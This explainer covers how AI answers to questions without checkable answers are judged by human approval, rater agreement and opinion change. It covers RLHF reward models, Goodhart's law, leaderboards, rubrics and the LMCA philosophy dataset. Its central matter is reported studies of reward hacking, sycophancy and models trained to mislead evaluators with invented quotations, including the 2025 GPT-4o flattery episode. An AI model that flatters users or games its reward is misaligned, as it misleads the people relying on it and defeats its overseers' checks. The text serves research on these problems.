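# Human Agreement and Opinion Change as Tests of Answer Quality for Questions Without Checkable Answers

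## What agreement and opinion change measure

Human agreement and opinion change are two ways of judging an answer when nothing apart from people's opinions can settle whether it is right. Agreement covers approval (readers say the answer is good) and concurrence (separate readers give it similar marks). Opinion change is the change in a person's stated view after reading an answer or having a conversation. Both measures are older than computers. They matter for artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about philosophy, policy, strategy and personal values, and their developers need a way to judge which answers are better, both to compare finished models and to train new ones.

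The difficulty affects only non-verifiable questions. A question is *verifiable* if some procedure can check the answer without depending on anyone's opinion of it, and *non-verifiable* if no such check is available in practice, whether or not a correct answer exists. For example, whether Caesar slept well the night before he crossed the Rubicon has a correct answer, but we have no way to check it.

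### Questions with a checker

A short program can check a model's answer to a sum by comparing the final number with the known result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains and their checkers: algebra software or proof assistants for mathematics, test runs for code, proof checking for formal logic, database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for games. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, writes the checker as a function v(x, y), which equals 1 if y is a right answer to question x and 0 if it is wrong.

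Training can use that number directly. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes many answers, the checker marks them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the successful ones become more probable. The number that training pushes a model to increase is the *reward*. Designers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with:

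maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over possible answers have drifted from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. On hard questions almost every answer may score 0, so Liu and colleagues consider finding any successful answers to be the main difficulty of this method.

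A checker can miss errors, as when a wrong program passes a weak set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a checker which reads only the final answer gives the same mark to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess with invented steps. But anyone who suspects that a checker is missing errors can write a better test, and the new test's result will not depend on how persuasive the answer is.

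### Training without a checker

The standard substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model on answers that people have written as examples. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward in the formula above. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry equation, which turns the gap between two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability of preference:

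P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Comparisons can therefore rank answers without showing that the top one is good.

Comparisons also don't record why a rater chose an answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but may have done so for the name, the caution or the length, and the label would be the same in each case. The name could have been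 checked against a database, but for a question about the morality of eating meat, the label may be the only evidence of which answer is better.

Some developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing use of rubrics in training to the fact that verifiable rewards don't cover open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks one large judgement into smaller ones, some of which may be checkable, such as whether the answer cites the statute. Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and a *judge*, human or model, still has to apply the vaguer ones.

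### Three kinds of non-verifiable question

Some questions have a true answer, but checking it would be too slow, expensive or dangerous. The effect of a rent cap on a city's housing supply over fifteen years, for example, will become fairly clear only long after anyone needed the advice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a harder case, which is whether a very capable AI system would behave well after release. Nobody can safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm. For such questions, quality means truth or, for forecasts, calibration (about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, for example). Researchers can sometimes assemble an *answer key*, a set of known correct answers, from similar cases, and a measure of quality that fails on those cases deserves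 little trust on questions without a key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended, and tasks that an expert can check but a layperson cannot.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines contested conceptual questions as those with no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Examples are whether we have free will and which moral theory is right. The paper proposes judging the arguments and leaving the conclusion open. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare, is that it breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. A utilitarian and a critic can both see that this objection is nearly irrelevant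 against someone who defended the theory only for finite cases. Quality here could mean that an answer's reasoning is relevant, free of error and responsive to the known objections, which is roughly what experts try to assess when they rate arguments. It is a further assumption, though a reasonable one, that such reasoning brings people closer to the right conclusion.

Other questions concern value or taste, such as whether a town should spend its surplus on a library or a swimming pool, or which of two funeral poems is finer. For these, quality might mean fit with the asker's own values, a fair account of what each choice gives up, or a verdict that the people affected would still accept after thinking it over. These standards can conflict, and each raises the question of whose values count. Liu and colleagues leave open whether training should aim at average preferences, those of particular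 groups, or some compromise among them.

Even so, a value argument usually rests on factual premises, and those can be checked. "The pool will cost £400,000 a year to run" is true or false, and getting it wrong makes an answer worse, even though the conclusion can't be checked. Many questions have both checkable and uncheckable parts. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory, where what would make a voting rule fair is a conceptual question, but mathematicians can prove whether a given set of requirements is consistent.

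### The two families of measure

The simplest *agreement measure* is the share of readers who approve:

approval = (readers who approve of the answer) / (readers asked)

The other common one, *inter-rater agreement*, describes how closely independent raters' scores of the same items match. If one rater gives scores x₁, x₂, … to a set of answers and another gives y₁, y₂, …, with averages x̄ and ȳ, their correlation is

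r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation between two raters' scores runs from −1 (a perfect inverse linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). Unlike approval, which describes how a group of readers judged an answer, the correlation describes the raters. A harsh rater who always marks twenty points below a lenient one still correlates perfectly with him, because the formula subtracts each rater's own average.

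Opinion change needs a comparison group. People drift between two surveys because of the news, or because they answered carelessly the first time. Experimenters therefore assign people at random, show the answer to one group (the treated group) and something irrelevant to the other (the control group), and subtract:

opinion change = (mean after − mean before, treated) − (mean after − mean before, control)

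Researchers using any of these numbers need to establish its *validity*, meaning that it tracks the quality it is meant to stand for. They can do this by correlating the measure with correctness if there is an answer key, but otherwise they have to argue for it.

### One question, two answers

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A town is considering replacing the traffic lights at a busy junction with a roundabout. A hundred residents read answer A, a hundred read answer B, and a hundred read a text about gardening. Everyone rates their support for the roundabout from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Each answer contains ten factual claims, and an engineer checks them all.

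| | Answer A | Answer B | Gardening text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who approve | 78 of 100 | 61 of 100 | not asked |
| Mean support before | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Mean support after | 54 | 67 | 52 |
| Opinion change, net of control | +3 | +14 | none |
| True claims | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | not checked |

Approval ranks A first. Opinion change ranks B first by a wide margin. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error on each net figure is about 2.8, so A's effect is hard to distinguish from zero, while B's is clear. Accuracy gives the same order as opinion change here. Barring a tie, it had to match one of the two measures, because two answers can be ranked in only two ways. If the engineer had instead found nine true claims in A and six in B, accuracy would match approval, and no other number in the table would need to change. The residents' responses alone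 therefore can't show which answer is more accurate.

An answer C that tells residents, correctly and with good evidence, that what they already think is right could score ten out of ten for accuracy and zero for opinion change. B may also be bad advice despite its nine true claims. If its one false claim is that the site is wide enough for a roundabout, B has moved people fourteen points towards a mistake.

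### What neither measure contains

Opinion change has a size and a direction, but measuring it doesn't show which direction is better. A supporter of the roundabout would see B's +14 as education, while an opponent would see it as damage. Persuasion is evidence of quality only if there is an answer key or people show a *truth advantage*, meaning that true claims persuade them better than false ones argued with equal skill. Experiments on conspiracy theories have begun to test whether people show this advantage.

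A different weakness of agreement is that raters can share an error. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of the answer's real quality, an error common to all the raters (such as a liking for a confident tone) and a private error of that rater's own, and that the three vary independently from answer to answer. Suppose also that quality and private error each have a variance of 1. With no shared error, two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, one rater's scores correlate with quality at 0.71, and the average score of a very large panel correlates with quality at close to 1. Now add a shared error with a variance of 3. The correlation between raters rises to 0.8, but a single rater's correlation with quality falls to 0.45. The panel average's correlation with quality cannot exceed 0.5, however many raters are added, because averaging reduces private errors but not the shared one.

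Well-qualified experts have agreed on a wrong answer before. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. A survey of experts in 1880 would presumably have found high agreement. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887, and then Einstein's special relativity in 1905, changed physicists' minds, but nobody can run an equivalent experiment on the ethics of population size.

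Low agreement does not prove that a measure is bad either. On a question of taste, raters may disagree because they want different things, and each may be reporting their own preference accurately.

An important shared error for chatbots is *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Readers tend to approve of answers that flatter them or confirm their views, and deployed chatbots have been sycophantic as a result. Sycophancy can also make agreement and opinion change give different results, since an answer that repeats a reader's opinion may win approval without changing it.

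### When the measure becomes the reward

The measurements discussed so far were of fixed answers, but training changes the answers to score higher on the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The usual example in machine learning is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

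A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains the whole mechanism. A model can give three answers to a question:

| | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third answer | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward combines true quality with an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of. Across the answers the model ordinarily produces, weighted by frequency, the reward tracks quality fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.88, but optimizing for it selects the worst of the three answers.

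The damage depends on how hard one optimises. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. With these numbers, expected quality rises from 0.74 for a single sample to 0.84 at n = 4, because the first answer usually beats the second. By n = 100, the rare third answer turns up 87% of the time, and expected quality has fallen to 0.47. A developer who checked only up to n = 4 would see the improvement and miss the later decline.

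*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes regressional from extremal Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores partly picks lucky noise, and the winner is worse than its score suggests without being bad. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads outside the range in which the measure and the goal went together, and their relationship can change sharply. The third answer above is an extremal case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that much depends on the error's rare large values. If the error follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades only very slowly as selection tightens. If large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative. By the paper's rule of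 thumb for such thick tails, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 supports choosing roughly the top half of candidates and no finer selection. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than agreement measures reach on hard questions.

Experiments with language models show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model to stand in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). The KL penalty that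 designers rely on to limit this divergence acted much like stopping early. It did not measurably improve the trade-off between divergence and the large model's score, although this result may depend on the training settings.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the achievable gain. The ceiling grows with the square root of either the permitted drift or, roughly, the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results fitted the predicted curve closely. Over that five-hundredfold increase, the square root of the logarithm grows by about 40%.

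Both studies used a model trained to predict what people prefer as the standard of truth, so the experiments measure the loss between an imitation of human approval and what it imitates. Even a perfect imitation would leave a second gap, between approval and quality. This gap is more worrying for non-verifiable questions because more preference data cannot close it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, leaving those they are least likely to catch.

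A model trained under such pressure may learn behavior that doesn't look like cheating. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the reward scored surface features of the text and did not penalize declining to commit to a conclusion. The trained model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided taking a position. Its reward rose without any gain in correctness, which could be detected because the legal tasks had known answers. If opinion change were the reward, the corresponding shortcut would be whatever changes readers' opinions most, and on a question without a known answer there would be no correctness scores to reveal it.

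## User votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot users vote on answers mainly by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer, or by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers also pay crowdworkers to make such comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on these comparisons. Votes cost developers little, and people can cast them on any question, including those that no program can check.

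### From votes to a reward

Suppose a user describes her plan to open a café and asks a chatbot what it thinks. Answer A praises the plan. Answer B points out that the rent is higher than the likely takings. A hundred people compare the two answers, and 75 prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry equation, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Fitting the equation means finding the d that makes the recorded votes most probable, which is the d that maximises

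75 × ln[1/(1 + e^−d)] + 25 × ln[1/(1 + e^d)]

This sum is largest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of 0.75, so d = ln(75/25), or about 1.10.

A reward model does this for many thousands of questions at once, and it also has to score answers that nobody has voted on. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which developers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the model converts the question and answer into numerical features (4,096 in a small Llama model), and the score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights until the answers that won their comparisons tend to score higher. Any trait that separates winners from losers can gain weight, including accuracy, politeness or length.

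Developers then train the chatbot to maximise the average score minus β times its divergence from the starting model. With only two possible answers, the best solution is simple:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(d/β)

If the chatbot originally praised the café plan 20% of the time, the odds of praise were 1 to 4. At β = 1 the odds triple, and the chatbot praises the plan 43% of the time. This rises to 69% at β = 0.5 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. With a penalty that weak, almost no user would see the warning about the rent, even though a quarter of the voters preferred it.

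### Agreement with the user in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence on whether real votes favour answers like A. It examined 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. This model was essentially the weighted sum described above, with 23 named features in place of thousands of unnamed ones. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, and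 no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

The same researchers also measured how often a false but agreeable answer beats a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. To make the agreeable answers hard to resist, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody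 else's mistake, and a user who held the belief would presumably find the agreeable answer more tempting.

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But during reinforcement learning with the same reward model, answers repeated users' mistakes more often, and feedback was more often slanted towards the user's own opinion of the work.

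But counting agreement is flawed, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore use a language model to label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model then scores each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma's group used, Chatbot Arena is a public voting site, and Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries.

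| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie. The overall preference for agreement is therefore weak, and part of it is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is worrying because voters favoured validation even when the grader classed the user as wrong, but this figure depends on the grader's judgment. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. However, whether a moral claim is "invalid" is often a non-verifiable question, so the match with human labellers can't establish that the grader was right.

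A weak preference can have a large effect after training. If only 55 of the 100 voters had preferred praise for the café, the gap in scores would be 0.2. At β = 0.1, that gap would raise the share of answers that praise it from 20% to 65%.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Voters who want the truth may still approve of a wrong answer because they can't spot the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this using two tasks with an answer key. In one, a small Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other, a second small model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one.

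Training with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes raised approval of the reading answers by 9.4 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, where the reward was passing the two easiest tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained reading model invented more plausible quotations and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

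Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The reward model scored answers about a story without seeing the story. The training program also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result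 may also have depended on the older model.

The original numbers are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does to checkable answers, but the flawed experiment may be a better guide to questions without checkable answers. When a chatbot answers a question about free will, a developer has no full story to give the reward model, so the reward can depend on how convincing the answer sounds but not on whether it is correct.

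### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a released product was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

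OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

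User approval misled OpenAI again when it reviewed the update. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Such a test will not catch a model that has learned to flatter if users like flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later described this as the wrong call.

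In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help with advice that users come to regret, but not with mistakes they never discover.

An experiment on personal advice gives another reason to doubt user votes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read a hypothetical chat about an interpersonal conflict or had a live one, with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. Those given the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, by 28% in the hypothetical chats and 10% in the live ones. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the sycophantic model less often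 encouraged people to consider the other person's perspective.

Whether someone should apologise can't be verified, so the drop doesn't prove the advice was wrong in any particular case. But the ratings clearly didn't reflect an effect on the users' relationships. Since the flattered participants expected to come back more, a developer who tracked repeat use instead of votes could reward the same behaviour.

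### Public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking using the same mathematics as a reward model, except that it scores each model rather than each answer. Leaderboards often present these scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

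Such a leaderboard has the advantage of covering whatever people ask without an answer key, but the voting is a weakness. Wen and colleagues point out that companies evaluate, train and advertise their models using votes that often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on each. They also cite earlier findings that evaluators approve of flawed answers when they are long or assertive. In one case they list, a model trained on upvotes from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites produced longer answers of lower quality.

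A statistical correction is possible. The analyst adds a term for the difference in length (or in formatting, such as the number of bullet points) to the equation:

P(model 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂ + γ × length difference))

The fitted γ accounts for the wins that length can explain, so the scores s₁ and s₂ compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. AlpacaEval imitates a voting leaderboard by having a language model cast the votes. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which one small trained model scored 55.0 and the original GPT-4 scored 22.1. With the length correction, the small model fell to 30.4 and GPT-4 rose to 35.3. Because a language model cast these votes, the results don't measure how much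 length sways people.

A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something the reader needed, and the correction may discount that too. The correction also adjusts only for features that someone thought to include, and unwarranted confidence is harder to count than length.

### Rubrics as rewards

The main current alternative is to reward a model for answers that meet the criteria in a rubric. A judge model takes the question, answer and rubric and returns a score, for instance the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Chen and colleagues distinguish *analytic* rubrics, which have separate grades for several dimensions of quality, from *atomic* ones, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. For the café plan, one such question might be whether the answer compares the rent with the expected takings. Developers can read an atomic rubric, see why an answer scored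 badly, and delete a criterion that turns out to reward padding.

Goodhart's law applies to rubrics too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward kept climbing almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off early, at around 55–65%. They then started with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps, always giving the newest half the weight. They also replaced absolute scores with comparisons between stories. With these changes, the win rate reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. GPT-5.2 picked the winners for these win rates. To confirm that the stories had improved, Motwani and colleagues asked human readers to vote, and the readers preferred the new stories 70.5% of the time.

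Rubric-ARM, the system that Xu and colleagues built, brings votes into the rubric itself. It consists of two language models with 8 billion parameters each. One, the rubric generator, reads a question and writes criteria for answering it. The other, the judge, reads the question, two answers and the rubric, and picks a winner. The training data record which answer was preferred in each pair, and both models receive the same basic reward:

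R = 1 if the judge picks the recorded winner, and 0 otherwise

The judge also earns a bonus for working through the criteria in the required format. The two models take turns training, starting with the judge, and each stays fixed while the other trains.

Rubric-ARM does well by its own standard, averaging 74.8 across a set of benchmarks for judges, compared with 58.9 for an untrained model of the same size prompted to write rubrics and judge answers. In one example, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. An older judge model chose an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with a rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the answer that did.

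This reward depends only on whether a criterion helps the judge predict the recorded choice, not on whether the criterion is good. Three-quarters of the voters preferred praise for the café plan, so on similar questions a rubric based on encouragement would earn the reward more often than one based on discussion of the rent. The written criteria make the standard easier to inspect, but the standard is still approval. In some preference datasets, language models supply the labels, which adds another imitation of human approval between the voter and the reward.

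Criteria that sound admirable can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that tended to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained to emphasise the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement while others reduced it. Instead of learning criteria from votes, a developer can ask specialists to write them, as researchers have done for philosophical arguments.

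### Questions of taste

Defenders of voting can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing to requests that depend on the user's own taste. If a user asks for a limerick for a friend's birthday and prefers the first of two, that one is better for her purposes, and she isn't making a mistake that an expert could correct. For requests like this, approval is close to what developers want to measure, and human readers were a sensible final test in the fiction experiment.

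The vote that matters is the user's own, but a reward model usually learns from other people's votes. Suppose 60% of users strongly prefer limericks that rhyme properly and 40% strongly prefer ones that break the pattern for a joke. A reward model that gives each limerick a single score would learn a mild preference for proper rhymes, which describes neither group. If the penalty for departing from the original model is weak, training would then give nearly everyone proper rhymes.

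Telling the chatbot about the user, the obvious remedy, can make its answers to other questions worse. A user's profile is relevant to which limerick she will enjoy, but not to whether her rent is affordable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points across 14 models.

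It can also be hard to tell whether a question is one of taste. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem when the user said he liked it or had written it. The extra praise may be harmless if he only wants to enjoy his poem. But if he is deciding whether to send it to a magazine, he needs to know what an editor will think, and his approval of the feedback is poor evidence of that.

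## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of texts that defend positions on contested questions, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of how good each critique is. Researchers test a language model by asking it to rate the same critiques and comparing its ratings with the experts'.

The dataset is based on the idea that people can agree about how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion. As Cooper and colleagues point out, philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. An argument is also easier to judge when it responds to a specific text, because a rater can see what the text already concedes.

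The first paper on LMCA, from September 2025, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. Rating a critique takes much longer than voting on a leaderboard. A short one takes about 5–15 minutes, and the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that rating sometimes takes more than half an hour.

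### Seven ratings

Raters follow a long rubric and give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
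| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes to no argument at all |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection (1) or raises several independent ones (0) |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

A critique that makes true but irrelevant points can get full marks for correctness and none for centrality. One that refutes the position but adds a false aside keeps its strength but loses some correctness. An appeal to authority scores 0 for strength unless it comes with reasons. An example is answering a defence of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, with "most philosophers think dualism is false".

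Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Suppose a text argues that fish feel pain, with a 50% chance that their behaviour proves it and an independent 50% chance that their anatomy does, for a combined 75%. Refuting the behavioural claim completely would cut the total to 50%, a fall of one third, so that claim has a centrality of 1/3. A critique with a strength of 0.6 would cut the behavioural claim from 50% to 20% and the total from 75% to 60%, a fall of one fifth (1/3 × 0.6).

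Multiplying centrality by strength also reduces the effect of ambiguity about what a critique attacks. One critique in the dataset objects that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces voters to think tactically. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They seem to have disagreed about what exactly it was attacking, but their products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave it 0.35 overall. Two other raters' products were 0.28 and 0.21, so multiplying removes only part of the disagreement.

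### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that factual premises alone never entail a moral conclusion, and they call this the is/ought gap. One position in LMCA claims to bridge the gap, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks and could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. According to another, the "ought" is in premise 2. If everything she believes is true, then whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

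The table shows Cooper's ratings of both critiques, and the ratings that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave to the mistaken one.

| | Premise 1 critique, Cooper | Premise 1 critique, Opus 4 | Premise 2 critique, Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
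| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Opus 4 identified premise 1 as describing a belief, but still accepted that a moral claim inside the belief makes the premise a moral one. Two other experts agreed closely with Cooper. They rated the premise 1 critique 0.00 and 0.05 overall, and the premise 2 critique 0.95 and 1.00.

Raters can agree more easily here than in most of philosophy, because the error about premise 1 is close to a logical one. The full marks for the premise 2 critique are more debatable. A defender of the argument could reply that being true is a factual property of a belief, whatever the belief is about, and all three raters gave that reply no weight by scoring the critique's strength at 1.00.

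The 2025 paper turns such ratings into a *weighted pairwise ranking error*. For two critiques of the same position, the error is

- 0 if the model puts them in the same order as the expert,
- the gap between the expert's two overall ratings if the model reverses the order,
- half that gap if the model rates them equally.

The model's error is an average over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Cooper's two ratings here are 1.00 apart. Opus 4 rated the worthless critique 0.9, so rating the premise 2 critique 0.8 would have reversed the order and produced an error of 1.00, the largest possible. Rating it 0.95 would have produced no error, despite the 0.9 for the worthless critique. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 produces an error of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small gap may be noise.

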